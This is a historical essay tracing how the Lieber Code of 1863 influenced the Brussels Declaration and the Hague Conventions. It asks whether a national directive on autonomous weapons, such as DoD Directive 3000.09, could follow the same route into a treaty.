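# From the Lieber Code to the Hague Conventions: a precedent for an autonomous-weapons treaty?

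## What was the Lieber Code, and what is it said to show?

The Lieber Code is the common name for General Orders No. 100, instructions on conduct in war that the Union army issued to its soldiers on 24 April 1863, during the American Civil War. Francis Lieber, a Prussian-born professor at Columbia College in New York, drafted it. Its 157 short articles covered prisoners, spies, guerrillas, flags of truce, occupied towns and the property of enemy civilians, and they bound only the United States Army. In 1899 and 1907, states meeting at The Hague adopted conventions on land warfare. Much of what Lieber had written reappeared in the rules annexed to those conventions, the Hague Regulations.

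So an instruction that one government wrote for its own troops became, in substance, the core of a treaty. Could the same happen with autonomous weapons? These are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The American policy on developing and using them is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. States have debated the subject at the United Nations for well over a decade, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) attributes part of the slow progress to disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon. A government that has already written its definitions and rules might seem to have done some of the diplomats' work, as Lieber did.

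### Whom each kind of rule binds

The comparison depends on some legal distinctions. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, is the set of international rules on how wars may be fought. In a short history of the Code, the Library of Congress divides these rules into those that limit the means and methods of fighting and those that protect people and property. Today lawyers find them in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977, in the Hague Conventions, and in custom. Army orders are not among these sources, because an order and a treaty differ in whom they bind and in what happens when someone breaks them.

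| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Army order or directive (a national instruction) | The forces and offices of the government that issues it | That government's own discipline, such as a court-martial or a dismissal. Other states cannot insist on it |
| Political declaration | No state in law; the states that endorse it make a public promise | Criticism and diplomatic pressure |
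| Treaty that a state has signed but not ratified | The state must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but the detailed rules do not usually bind it yet | Protest, and little else |
| Treaty that a state has ratified | Every state that has ratified, once the treaty is in force | Protest, claims for compensation, lawful countermeasures, and trials of individuals in national or international courts |
| Customary international law | All states, except any that objected persistently while the rule was forming | The same means as for a ratified treaty, but the accuser must first prove that the rule exists |

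A document's title does not reliably show where it belongs in this table. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned explosive rifle bullets, was a treaty, and Carnahan's *The Lieber Code* lists it among the earliest treaties on the law of war. The Brussels Declaration of 1874, a draft code of land warfare, was not binding because no state ratified it.

A government's instructions to its soldiers can also help to make international law by contributing to custom, which arises when states generally follow a rule and accept it as law. The instructions are evidence on both points, so lawyers who want to prove a custom read army manuals. No other state needs to sign the instructions, but they help to make law only if other states do likewise.

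A government can also change its own instructions without other states' consent, but it cannot rewrite a treaty it has ratified that way. A guide on the Federation of American Scientists website describes Pentagon directives as documents for managing the department's internal business. Just Security reported that in 2026 the White House issued a memorandum telling the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days.

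### Why the Union army wanted written rules

At the start of the Civil War, the Lincoln administration denied the Confederates any standing under the law of war. It held that secession was unconstitutional and that the enemy was therefore a large, well-organised group of rebels. Carnahan traces how quickly that position gave way. In April 1861 Lincoln announced that anyone who attacked American shipping under Confederate authority would answer for piracy. A court then sentenced a captured privateer officer to death, and the Confederates put a captured New York colonel on death row in the Virginia state penitentiary, threatening to hang a prisoner in return. By the end of January 1862 the administration had backed down. Within a fortnight it opened talks on a formal exchange of prisoners, after Lieber and other experts advised that an agreement on humanitarian grounds would not mean recognising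 the Confederacy.

The Union was thus already giving Confederate soldiers the rights of prisoners of war more than a year before the Code appeared, but few of its officers knew what those rights were. The army had grown from about 16,000 officers and men at the start of 1861 to almost a million by the end of 1864, and most of the new officers came straight from civilian life and had to improvise. HistoryNet contrasts General Robert Milroy, who tried to extort money from local people in retaliation for guerrilla attacks and threatened to execute anyone who resisted, with General George McClellan, whose leniency towards Confederate civilians led ardent Unionists to accuse him of sympathy with slaveholders.

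Lieber wrote the first text in response to the problem of guerrillas. Henry Halleck, a lawyer by training and an authority on international law, had fought them in Missouri before he took command of all the Union armies in July 1862. On 6 August he complained to Lieber that the Confederate authorities claimed a right to send men dressed as peaceful citizens to ambush his troops and burn bridges. The question was which of these people were soldiers and which the army could punish. Lieber replied with a pamphlet on guerrilla parties, and Halleck had 5,000 copies printed for his officers.

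Slavery raised questions that no European textbook writer had needed to answer. Enslaved people were escaping to Union lines, and commanders disagreed about what to do with them. When the Union began to recruit Black regiments, the Confederates treated the Black soldiers they captured as escaped slaves and refused them prisoner-of-war status.

Lieber was unusually qualified for the work. He had fought in the Prussian army in 1815 and nearly died of a wound. He then taught for about twenty years at South Carolina College, where he built up large files on military and diplomatic practice in Europe and the Americas. Carnahan notes that these files allowed him to check what earlier writers called law against what armies had actually done. According to The American Scholar's *Moral Principle vs. Military Necessity*, slavery disgusted Lieber during his years in South Carolina, but he bought several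 slaves for his household. One of his sons died fighting for the Confederacy, and the other two joined the Union army.

In November 1862 Lieber pressed Halleck for "a set of rules and definitions providing for the most urgent cases". On 17 December the War Department appointed a board to revise the Articles of War, the army's disciplinary statute, and to propose a code for armies in the field. Major General Ethan Allen Hitchcock presided. Besides Lieber, the board had four generals according to Carnahan and three according to HistoryNet. The generals revised the Articles themselves and left the code to Lieber, who had a draft ready for them by the end of February. They changed little. Lincoln approved the text, the War Department published it as General Orders No. 100, and commanders received it in May.

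Lieber titled his draft *A Code for the Government of Armies in the Field*, and the rest of the title described its rules as authorised by the laws and usages of land warfare. The title matters for what came later because it presented his orders for one army as rules that already bound every army. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, establishes policy for a single department.

Kings had issued ordinances for their soldiers long before the Lieber Code; the Library of Congress mentions those of Richard II of England at Durham in 1385 and Charles VII of France at Orléans in 1439. The Code's ideas also predated it. The eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel had argued that civilians who pose no danger should not be harmed, and Rousseau that wars are fought between states and not between peoples. Lieber complained that in this literature "nearly everything was floating". His contribution was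 to codify scattered customs and practices by writing them down as one agreed text. Garner, in *General Order 100 Revisited*, calls the result the first codification of humanitarian rules for land warfare.

### What the Code allowed and what it forbade

Most of the Code depends on the idea of military necessity. In article 14 of *General Orders No. 100*, Lieber defined this as measures that are indispensable for securing the ends of the war and lawful under the modern law and usages of war. Under article 15, necessity allows an army to kill armed enemies and other people whose deaths are "incidentally unavoidable", destroy property, obstruct trade and travel, and withhold food from the enemy. Under article 16, necessity never excuses cruelty for its own sake or for revenge, torture to extort confessions, poison, the wanton devastation of a district, or perfidy, which means deceiving an enemy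 by abusing his trust. More generally, it does not excuse any hostile act that makes the return to peace unnecessarily difficult.

The Confederate secretary of war, James Seddon, attacked this within two months. He wrote that a commander could use such a code to justify either honourable conduct or "the warfare of the barbarous hordes who overran the Roman Empire". Carnahan grants some truth in this, particularly over private property, but answers that Seddon had ignored the second condition, under which necessity could not excuse the breach of a specific rule. Later war crimes tribunals have generally agreed. Carnahan's answer is good where Lieber wrote a specific rule with no exception, but much weaker for the many rules that contain their own exception for necessity, because there the second condition adds nothing to the first.

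The treatment of civilians is one example. In article 22 Lieber recorded the principle that the unarmed citizen "is to be spared in person, property, and honor", but only as much as the exigencies of war would admit. Article 21 classed the same citizen as an enemy, subject to the hardships of the war. An army could starve unarmed enemies as well as armed ones to hasten surrender (article 17). If the commander of a besieged town sent civilians out to save food, the besieger could drive them back in (article 18). Commanders were supposed to give warning before bombarding a place, but they broke no law if they didn't (article 19). Lieber was far stricter about what soldiers did on their own initiative. Robbery, pillage, rape and the killing of inhabitants carried the death penalty or another severe punishment, and an officer could kill a soldier on the spot for disobeying an order to stop (article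 44).

The rules on quarter, the acceptance of an enemy's surrender, show much the same tension. Article 60 forbids any body of troops to declare that it will give no quarter, but it allows a commander "in great straits" to order his men to take no prisoners when he cannot save himself otherwise. Enemy troops known to refuse quarter receive none (article 62). If a captive is found within three days of the battle to belong to such a corps, his captors may put him to death even though they have already spared him (article 66). Prisoners the army keeps must receive plain and wholesome food "whenever practicable" and medical care if wounded, and their captors may not use violence to extract information from them (articles 76, 79 and 80).

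The ban on poison is the Lieber Code's clearest example of a rule without exceptions. Article 70 prohibits all use of poison, whether in wells, food or weapons, and anyone who uses it loses the protection of the law of war.

Two armies at war had no court above them, so each enforced the rules through retaliation, that is, by answering an enemy's breach with an act that would otherwise be unlawful. Lieber called retaliation the sternest feature of war but thought that a reckless enemy often left no other protection (article 27). He allowed it only as "protective retribution", never as mere revenge, and only after a careful inquiry into what had happened (article 28). It could still fall on people who had done nothing wrong, since article 59 exposes all prisoners of war to it.

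Lieber went further than the law of his own country on slavery and colour. He wrote in article 42 that slavery exists by local law only and that the law of nature and nations has never acknowledged it. Under article 43, therefore, anyone the enemy held in slavery became free on reaching the Union forces, and no American officer could send that person back. Under article 57, no belligerent may refuse soldiers' status to men of a certain "class, color, or condition" who are properly organised as troops. Article 58 backs this rule with a threat of retaliation if the enemy enslaved captured Union soldiers. Because the United States could not enslave prisoners in return, "death must be the retaliation".

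Lieber answers Halleck's original question in articles 81 to 85. Partisans who wear uniform and belong to the army are soldiers, even when they operate far from its main body, and become prisoners of war if captured. Men who fight without a commission and go home between raids to pass as peaceful citizens are not soldiers, and the army may treat them "summarily as highway robbers or pirates". Disguised scouts are executed as spies. Armed prowlers who slip through the lines to rob, or to destroy bridges and telegraph wires, have no claim to prisoner-of-war status. Inhabitants of occupied territory who rise against the occupier may suffer death, and conspirators caught before any rising are not prisoners of war either. But people who take up arms under proper authority before the invader has occupied their district are entitled to that status (article 51). Whether a civilian who took up arms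 was a lawful enemy or a criminal could therefore depend on whether the invading army had already occupied his district.

### How far anyone obeyed it

Article 13 of the Code assigned offences under the army's statutes to courts-martial and all others to military commissions, but historians doubt that the Code did much to restrain the Union's campaigns. The American Scholar cites Harry Stout, who concludes that Union generals took little interest in the Code and soldiers took none, and Mark Grimsley, who thinks it was devoted to justifying a war to destroy the Confederacy. In 1864 General William Tecumseh Sherman's forces shelled Atlanta, evicted its inhabitants and burned factories and fields on their way through the Deep South. Lieber admired Sherman's boldness when he read of this.

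Grimsley's charge probably overstates the Code's importance. The American Scholar objects that a Union determined to win needed no treatise to permit Sherman's campaign, and the dates support the objection, since the hard war began before the Code and continued after it. In the summer of 1862, before Lieber had drafted anything, General John Pope ordered his troops to live off the land and held civilians responsible for sabotage near their homes.

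Prisoner policy is better evidence of the Code's influence, but there too the practice came first. The Union had conceded prisoner-of-war status by early 1862, partly because the Confederates held Union soldiers and were ready to hang them in reprisal. Lieber's articles gave inexperienced officers instructions for carrying out that policy. The Library of Congress adds that the Confederate government applied some of the rules even though it dismissed the Code as "confused, unassorted, and undiscriminating". The most likely reason it applied them is again that both sides had an interest in how prisoners were treated.

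The Government Printing Office reprinted the order in 1898, and it remained the army's standard guidance until a new manual replaced it in 1914. In the Philippine-American War, which began in 1899, American troops carried out reprisals that article 27 could seem to invite, such as punishing civilians for guerrilla attacks, and cited General Orders No. 100 as their justification. According to HistoryNet, the German army did the same in Belgium in the First World War. In both cases commanders ignored article 28, which requires careful inquiry and warns that unjust retaliation drags both sides towards savagery. Seddon's objection of 1863 looks stronger after the Philippines, since officers could find permission in the Code as easily as limits.

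None of this damaged the Code's standing among lawyers. Within a few years of the order, a justice of the US Supreme Court had praised it as an authoritative expression of the law of war, and it was gaining a place in international debate that, as The American Scholar observes, it never had on the battlefield. The Code spread abroad without a record of obedience at home. Likewise, evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its own Directive 3000.09 may tell us little about whether other states will borrow from it.

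### What "precedent" could mean

In May 1863 Lieber told Halleck that the Code would stand as "a contribution by the U.S. to the stock of common civilization". Later writers agree that it influenced later codes, though they differ on how much. Carnahan considers the Hague Regulations "directly adapted" from the Code. The published summary of Baxter's *The first modern codification of the Law of War* (1963) credits him with the slightly weaker claim that they were "very largely inspired" by it. The historian Geoffrey Best called it the quarry from which all the later codes were cut.

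The Code is now also invoked in arguments about artificial intelligence. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* opens with Lieber and draws from him the premise that lethal force requires a human being who can answer for it. The words it attributes to him, that no soldier may kill an enemy "who has laid down his arms", do not occur in the Code. They are closer to article 23 of the Hague Regulations, and Lieber's own rule on quarter was harsher. The *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, a project of the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US Military Academy, borrows his name and will run into 2027. Experts are writing the manual in consultation with states, and unlike the Code it is not an order to troops. The history raises the question of whether a national directive on autonomous weapons could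 follow the Code's route into a treaty, but neither work argues that it could, and nobody else seems to have done so in print.

Whether the Code is a precedent depends on what "precedent" means, and the word has several senses. In the most modest sense, it means that diplomats drafting a treaty will adopt definitions and rules that one government wrote for its own forces. To test this for the Code, one compares its articles with the treaty's and asks which texts the drafters had in front of them. For Directive 3000.09, one would look for its definition of an autonomous weapon, or its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", in other states' policies and in the drafts under discussion at the United Nations.

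A more ambitious claim is that the procedure can be repeated. A government facing a new problem in war has a specialist write rules for its own forces, other armies copy them, and a conference then works from the rules the armies already share. One success cannot show that this method is reliable. Showing that would require evidence from other national rules, both those that completed this process and those that began it but failed.

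The strongest claim is that states agreed because the Lieber Code existed, or agreed sooner and on more than they otherwise would have. Matching articles cannot prove this. A movement to restrain warfare had been growing in Europe since the Crimean War of the 1850s, and in 1864, a year after Lieber's order, governments concluded the first Geneva Convention, on the care of the wounded. They might have produced a code of land warfare without him, in different words. The causal claim still matters most to anyone who wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, since a good draft is of little use to governments that do not want to agree.

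## How did the rules get from an American army order to the Hague Conventions?

In the thirty-six years between the Lieber Code and the first Hague Conference, the US government did almost nothing to turn its order into a treaty. European professors, the Russian government and a private society of lawyers did most of that work. The United States stayed out of the Geneva Convention of 1864 until 1882, in keeping with its tradition of avoiding entangling alliances in Europe, and it had no delegate at the first conference on a code of land warfare. Doty, in *The United States and the Development of the Laws of Land Warfare*, traces an unbroken line from the text of the Code to the Hague Convention of 1907, but he calls the American role in the development of these laws "insignificant".

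At the start, the text had the legal force of an order to one army, or possibly less. Vöneky (2002), in *Der Lieber's Code und die Wurzeln des modernen Kriegsvölkerrechts*, classes it as a non-binding handbook, because the War Department issued it "for the information of all concerned". That is hard to square with the punishments that Lieber laid down for soldiers who broke the rules. The main steps up to 1899 were these:

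| Date | What happened | Legal force of the result |
|---|---|---|
| April 1863 | The Union army issues the Lieber Code | An order to American forces |
| 1866 | Johann Caspar Bluntschli, a Swiss jurist at Heidelberg, publishes a German translation | None |
| 1868 | Bluntschli publishes a code of the whole law of nations and reprints Lieber's English text | None |
| 1870 | The Franco-Prussian War begins; the German government gives its officers confidential instructions | Internal to the German army |
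| 1871 | A Dutch manual appears | Unofficial |
| 1872 | Fyodor Martens, a Russian jurist, proposes an international code to Russia's war minister | None |
| July–August 1874 | Fifteen European states negotiate the Brussels Declaration | None, because no state ratified it |
| 1877 | The first edition of the French manual appears | Unofficial |
| September 1880 | The Institute of International Law, a private society of jurists, adopts the Oxford Manual | None; a model for national laws |
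| August 1898 | Nicholas II of Russia calls for a peace conference | None |
| July 1899 | Twenty-six states finish work at The Hague on several conventions, one of them on land warfare | A treaty, binding on each state that ratifies it |

### Bluntschli's textbooks

European governments generally paid little attention to the Lieber Code when it appeared. According to Holquist, in *The Laws of War*, a few legal scholars did take notice, most importantly Lieber's friend Bluntschli. He translated the Code into German and included it in a book on the modern law of war, published just before Prussia and Austria went to war in 1866. Two years later he published *Das moderne Völkerrecht*, which set out the whole law of nations in numbered sections and included the full English text of the Code as an appendix. According to Vöneky (2011), in *Francis Lieber and the Lieber Code*, Lieber's work prompted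 Bluntschli to write it.

Neither book was legally binding, but Bluntschli took rules that Lieber had written for one side in an American war and presented them as the law of all civilised states, in a language that European officials and students read. A textbook by a Heidelberg professor was also a more normal thing to put before a European foreign ministry than a general order about Confederate guerrillas and escaped slaves.

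Martens, who later proposed a treaty to the Russian government, found Lieber's rules in Bluntschli's German law book. His master's thesis, on private property in wartime, discussed the Code at length and cited it from the book's appendix. In early 1870 the Russian Ministry of Education sent him on a study tour, and he attended Bluntschli's lectures in Heidelberg. He then took up the chair of international law at St Petersburg.

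### Did the Prussian army adopt the Code?

Lieber predicted in May 1863 that the English, the French and the Germans would base similar works on his Code. Many later writers hold that the Germans did so within seven years. The Library of Congress reports that the Prussian army translated the Code and endorsed it as a guideline for its soldiers in the war of 1870. Vöneky repeats the claim, and Doty's list of similar codes begins with "Prussia, 1870".

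The evidence for this is poor. Vöneky's footnote cites books by Sheldon Amos (1880) and Richard Hartigan (1983), but no Prussian document. Martens, writing much closer to the event, believed the opposite. In a letter of 1872 and a newspaper article of 1873, he praised the United States as the first government to give its army such a code and regretted that European states had so far failed to follow. He had studied under Bluntschli in 1870 and was near the French frontier early in the war, so he was well placed to hear of a Prussian code if there was a public one. But he was also arguing that Russia should now take the lead, which gave him a motive to say that the rest of Europe had done nothing.

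A confidential document would reconcile the two accounts. Bordwell's *Law In War* (1908) summarises a survey of how governments had instructed their troops, made by Gustave Moynier, a founder of the Institute of International Law. Moynier found that the German government had issued confidential instructions on conduct in warfare to its officers as early as 1870. These instructions may be the origin of the story about Prussia, and their secrecy would explain why Martens did not know of them. But Bordwell does not connect them with Lieber. It is reasonable to believe that German officers had written rules in 1870, but it is unproven that the rules were Lieber's.

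The rest of the usual list of countries that copied the Code should be read with similar caution. Vöneky dates a comparable Dutch manual to 1871 and says that France copied the Code in 1877, Switzerland in 1878, Serbia in 1879, Spain in 1882, Britain in 1884, Portugal in 1890 and Italy in 1896. Doty gives some different dates and adds Russia and Argentina. Bordwell describes a less impressive record. Moynier had concluded that governments had done little. The Dutch and French manuals were unofficial texts for officers' schools, and the Swiss one was still a draft. A Spanish manual of 1893 drew mainly on a congress that officers from Spain, Portugal and Latin America had held in Madrid the year before. The manual that the British War Office published in 1903 consisted of the Hague Regulations with notes by a professor.

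Every item on these lists except the Dutch manual and the German instructions is later than the Brussels conference of 1874. The officers who wrote the later ones could have taken their rules from the Brussels draft without reading Lieber. Most of the copying came after that first conference, and some of it after the treaty. These dates don't fit very well with an account in which one army writes rules, others copy them, and a conference then adopts what the armies already share.

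### The Brussels conference of 1874

The Franco-Prussian War gave governments a reason to meet. The French had fielded *francs-tireurs* (free shooters), militias that operated outside the regular army, and the Germans had responded with reprisals and collective punishment of civilians. The occupation was also expensive for the French. Bordwell cites a report to the French foreign minister that put German requisitions of goods at 327 million francs, taxes at 49 million and special levies at 39 million, not counting the 200 million that Paris had to pay under the armistice.

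Martens wrote to the Russian war minister, Dmitrii Miliutin, in 1872 to propose a conference on such abuses. According to Holquist, Martens argued that a written code of land warfare was feasible because the Americans had recently tried one and it had worked. Civil War historians today would not agree that it had worked particularly well, but Miliutin only had to find the argument plausible. The letter is the best evidence that the Lieber Code helped cause the later negotiations, as well as supplying them with wording. Holquist also names two causes unrelated to Lieber: European revulsion at the war in France, and Russia's sense of mission after securing the 1868 treaty against explosive bullets. These might well have produced some kind of conference on their own, but Lieber's example made it easier to propose that it write a comprehensive code.

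At the invitation of Tsar Alexander II, delegates from fifteen European states met in Brussels on 27 July 1874 to consider a Russian draft. On 27 August they adopted a declaration of 56 articles. The short history in lagen.nu's *Brussels Declaration, 1874* describes their changes to the draft as minor. Martens and Bluntschli, the two men who had done most to make Lieber known in Europe, advised the Russian and German delegations respectively. Holquist thinks this was probably the first time that legal scholars had helped to draft an international code instead of commenting on it afterwards, but Bordwell considers the Declaration largely the work of military men.

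The delegates quarrelled most over who had the right to fight. Under article 9, militia and volunteers had the rights of soldiers if they had a responsible commander, wore a fixed emblem that others could recognise at a distance, carried their arms openly and obeyed the laws of war. Under article 10, people who rose spontaneously against an approaching invader and had no time to organise only had to obey the laws of war. Large states with conscript armies could accept these rules. Small states disliked any fixed list of conditions because they depended on irregulars to make up their numbers. The Lieber Institute's *The 1892 Conferences on the Law of War published by Antoine Pillet* notes that Belgium and Switzerland depended on them in this way. Small states worried even more that neither article protected people who rose up in territory the enemy already held. The Belgian delegate, Baron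 Lambermont, objected that if a citizen faced a firing squad for defending his country, his own government should not have signed the sentence in advance.

The definition of occupation therefore mattered, because inhabitants lost any right to rise once an occupation began, and a fast-moving army could claim a whole province after a patrol had ridden through it. Article 1 settled this largely in favour of the weaker side by treating territory as occupied only when the hostile army actually had authority there, and only as far as it could exercise that authority. *The Origins of the Concept of Belligerent Occupation* (2010) describes arguments between strong and weak powers over this as dominating both the Brussels conference and the Hague conference of 1899.

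Other articles dealt with what the occupier could take. It could collect the existing taxes, but had to spend them on running the territory to the same extent as the lawful government had. Only a commander in chief or the highest civil authority could order special levies, and whoever paid was entitled to a receipt. Under article 7 the occupier could use public forests as a tenant would, taking the yield but preserving the property. The Germans had felled timber in French state forests, and a French court later held that an occupier could not cut large trees. The Austrian delegate took the same position at Brussels, but the others overruled him.

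No government ratified the result. Some were unwilling to accept it as a binding convention, and the Lieber Institute's *Gravitational Points of the 19th Century Law of War* refers to "insoluble problems". The small states feared that ratifying would license their own invasion. In January 1875 the British foreign secretary, Lord Derby, declined to take part in any further negotiations. The draft had no legal force, but fifteen governments had now discussed it line by line.

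### What governments hoped to gain

Public opinion was one source of pressure. *War is governance* finds that the codes governments issued individually did not satisfy citizens' growing concern about war. From the 1850s, the telegraph and the popular press quickly brought battlefield news home to people who had more ways than before to make their governments listen.

Written rules were also useful to armies. In *The German War Code*, the political scientist James Wilford Garner (1918) stresses that commanders who know their exact rights and duties are less likely to break the law out of ignorance. If both sides have the same rules, each can also hope that the other will treat prisoners the same way it does.

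Eyal Benvenisti and Doreen Lustig argue in *Monopolizing War* (2020) that the leading European governments were more concerned to protect soldiers from civilians than the other way round. French nationalists had twice refused to accept their government's surrender during the war of 1870–71, and the Paris Commune, a revolutionary government of the city, followed in 1871. On this view, arming the population against an invader meant putting "a gun on the shoulder of every socialist". A treaty that allowed only organised forces under responsible command to fight lawfully would protect governments against their own citizens as well as against the enemy. It would also protect private property and trade from the consequences of defeat.

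*Beyond the 'Sham' Critique and the Narrative of Humanitarianism* presents good evidence from the negotiations. According to the paper, a French society for prisoners of war associated with the Red Cross founder Henry Dunant had proposed a conference shortly before the Russian government sent its own invitations. Only representatives of states could then take part at Brussels. The talks were supposed to be confidential, but the public learned of them when somebody leaked the minutes to the French republican Léon Gambetta, who printed them in his newspaper. The delegates agreed to leave out civil wars. They protected undefended towns from bombardment but rejected a rule to protect residential districts inside defended towns.

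In a published reply to Benvenisti and Lustig's article, Jochen von Bernstorff objected that the interests at stake were mostly matters of military and foreign policy, and that small states acting together did much to shape the text. Benvenisti and Lustig answered that a state's foreign policy results from domestic struggles, and that governments wanted control over fighters who would not accept a surrender as well as over rebels.

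Still, the theory does not easily explain the behaviour of the small states. The Belgian and Swiss governments had property to protect and socialists to fear, like other governments, yet they fought to keep popular resistance lawful because they expected to be invaded. Fear of the armed citizen probably explains much of what the great powers wanted from a code, but it does not explain the text they obtained or why the first attempt failed. Not every great power was eager for a code, either. German generals in particular tended to prefer custom, which a commander could interpret to suit the needs of the moment.

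### The Oxford Manual of 1880

Lawyers continued to support the Brussels draft after governments dropped it. A group of them had founded the Institute of International Law (Institut de Droit International) in 1873, the year after Lieber's death, and Vöneky traces the idea of such a body partly to him. Within months of the Brussels conference, the Institute appointed a committee to study the draft Declaration. In its conclusions of 1875, the Institute defended the draft on the point that had divided the delegates, approving the distinction between regular fighters, peaceful inhabitants and irregulars who ignored the laws of war. It said this would not hamper even the most energetic national defence by an armed population, and suggested that orderly conditions would make such a defence more effective.

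Five years later the Institute published rules of its own. Moynier, also president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), drafted them, and according to lagen.nu's *Oxford Manual, 1880* the members adopted them unanimously. They did not seek a treaty, which they judged in the preface, reproduced by the ICRC, "might perhaps be premature or at least very difficult to obtain". Instead, they offered governments a manual to use "as the basis for national legislation in each State", and assured them that it contained no rash or extreme rules.

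The lawyers had gone back to Lieber's method. States would not bind themselves to one another, but each could still instruct its own troops, and if they all used the same model, their rules would converge. Only Argentina and Serbia adopted the manual as national law.

Bluntschli sent a copy to Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, whose reply became famous for the remark that perpetual peace is "a dream, and not even a good dream". In the same letter he argued that law requires an authority to enforce it, and that no third power would go to war merely because two others were breaking the laws of war. He attributed the improvement in conduct since the Thirty Years' War to softer manners, discipline, regular supplies and conscription, which brought educated men into the ranks. The only articles he expected to be effective were those that addressed commanders directly, such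 as the rules on the wounded, medical staff and prisoners.

Much of Moltke's letter supports national orders over treaties. An officer obeys his own army's discipline, and Moltke saw nothing comparable above the states. The letter is also strange coming from the head of an army that had supposedly endorsed a complete code of war ten years earlier, which is another reason to doubt the story about Prussia.

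### The Hague, 1899

The next attempt at a code of land warfare began on 24 August 1898, when the Russian foreign minister handed foreign diplomats in St Petersburg a proposal from Nicholas II for a conference on the growth of armaments. The proposal did not mention such a code. Other governments were unenthusiastic about limiting their armies, and in January 1899 a second Russian circular set out a longer programme that included revising the unratified Brussels Declaration. UNIDIR's *The Role and Importance of the Hague Conferences* places the conference at the end of a series of Russian initiatives that had begun with the ban on explosive bullets in 1868.

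Delegates of 26 states met from May to July. The United States now took part, as did Japan, China, Siam, Persia and Mexico. The delegates failed to agree on any limit to armaments, but on land warfare they could start from the Brussels articles. Martens presided over the group that went through these one by one, and most passed with modest changes.

The old quarrel over resistance resumed when the group reached the articles on occupation. Auguste Beernaert, the head of the Belgian delegation, argued that a small country should not grant an invader rights over its territory in advance. He thought it better to leave the most contentious matters to the general law of nations. Martens replied that silence would help the strong, since the inhabitants would have no agreed rule to appeal to. To meet the objection, he read out a declaration on 20 June that the conference could not foresee every case,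 but that states did not intend to leave unforeseen cases to the arbitrary judgment of commanders. Under the declaration, the principles of international law would continue to protect inhabitants and belligerents until there was a more complete code. Those principles came from established usage, "the laws of humanity" and the requirements of the public conscience.

Beernaert accepted this, and the group adopted the Brussels articles on who may fight. The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, still wanted an explicit statement that the inhabitants of an invaded country had a right to resist by all lawful means, and the Swiss delegate supported him. The German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, answered that soldiers were human too, and that exhausted troops needed to be sure the peaceful-looking peasants around them were really peaceful. Ardagh withdrew the proposal.

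States put the declaration, now known to lawyers as the Martens Clause, in the convention's preamble and added that the articles on lawful fighters had to be understood in light of it. The clause left open whether people under occupation could lawfully rise up, so Belgium, which held that they could, and Germany, which held that they could not, were both able to sign without conceding the point. The same disagreement had defeated the whole text in 1874.

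The clause has long been used beyond its original purpose, because it stops a state from arguing that whatever a treaty doesn't forbid is allowed. Lawyers still disagree about how far it goes. On the cautious reading, it confirms that custom still applies alongside the treaty and guides courts when a text is unclear. On a bolder reading, humanity and the public conscience are themselves sources of law, so a weapon could be unlawful even if no treaty or custom prohibited it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons rely on the clause for that reason.

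### What the treaty added

Article 1 of the convention on land warfare required each state to issue instructions to its army that conformed to the annexed Regulations. According to James Wilford Garner, the conference imposed this duty because so many states had failed to produce manuals voluntarily. Before 1899, a government could decide whether to issue an order like Lieber's and what to put in it. Once it ratified the treaty, it owed the other parties a duty to issue one, and they could complain if the order was missing or wrong.

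The German General Staff responded first, with a manual in 1902 that showed how little the duty could guarantee. The staff officers wrote that the law of war rested on custom, human friendliness and "a calculating egoism" rather than written law, and that only the fear of reprisals enforced it. Garner found that they rarely mentioned the Hague rules, and usually with derision, while he found no important departure from the Regulations in the American, British and French manuals. He was writing for his university's War Committee while the United States was fighting Germany, and this visibly affected his account. But Bordwell, who ten years earlier had called the German manual a work of great ability, also thought it paid too little attention to the Regulations. He attributed this to its sources, which went back to the Brussels draft. The American government saw no need for a new manual until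 1914, since Lieber's was still in force.

The treaties also had a limit that the army order did not. The Union army's instructions applied regardless of what the Confederates had agreed to. Under article 2 of the 1899 convention, the rules bound the parties only in wars among themselves, and ceased to bind them once a state outside the convention joined either side. The 1907 version also applied only "if all the belligerents are parties". Lawyers call this a general participation clause. It protected a state from obeying rules that one of its enemies had never accepted, but it also allowed a single small belligerent outside the treaty to suspend it for everyone.

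In the First World War, five of the belligerents had never ratified the 1907 convention, so on a strict reading it bound none of the belligerents. Garner argued that the 1899 convention, to which he counted all of them as parties, remained in force among states that had not ratified its successor. He also argued that most of the rules merely declared existing custom, which bound every army with or without a treaty.

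The second Hague Conference, in 1907, brought together 44 states and changed the land-war rules only slightly. People who rose against an approaching invader now had to carry their arms openly. A new article forbade an occupier to force inhabitants to give information about their own army, and several states, including Germany, refused to accept it. The conference also moved the articles on troops who cross into neutral territory to a separate convention, reducing the Regulations from 60 articles to 56.

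The most important change was a new article in the convention itself, article 3, which originated in a German proposal. It requires a state that violates the Regulations to pay compensation "if the case demands", and makes the state responsible for everything its armed forces do. An order from a government to its own soldiers gave a French villager whose house they had burned no right to demand damages. Article 3 made the violating state liable to other states, although it set up no court where anyone could claim the compensation.

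Garner's argument about custom succeeded after the Second World War. Defendants before the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, which tried the surviving German leaders in 1945–46, argued that the 1907 convention did not apply because several belligerents were not parties to it. The judges found it unnecessary to decide the point. They said the rules had been an advance on existing law when states adopted them, but that by 1939 all civilised nations recognised them as "declaratory of the laws and customs of war". The rules therefore bound Germany whether or not the convention applied. The judges' account was more cautious than Garner's, since it implied that some of the rules had been new in 1907 and had become custom through three decades of acceptance.

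An American military tribunal that also sat at Nuremberg considered how far army regulations can prove such acceptance. The judges held that regulations were not international law in themselves but "might have evidentiary value", particularly if armies had generally put them into practice. Doty applies this holding to the Lieber Code.

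## How much of the Hague Regulations comes from the Lieber Code?

The Code is usually described as the basis of the Hague rules. The Library of Congress calls it a template for the international codes of the late nineteenth century. At The Hague in 1899, Martens apparently called it "the basis of all subsequent efforts" to make war more humane. The American general George B. Davis reports this in *Working Memoranda*, a confidential brief for the American delegates to the 1907 conference.

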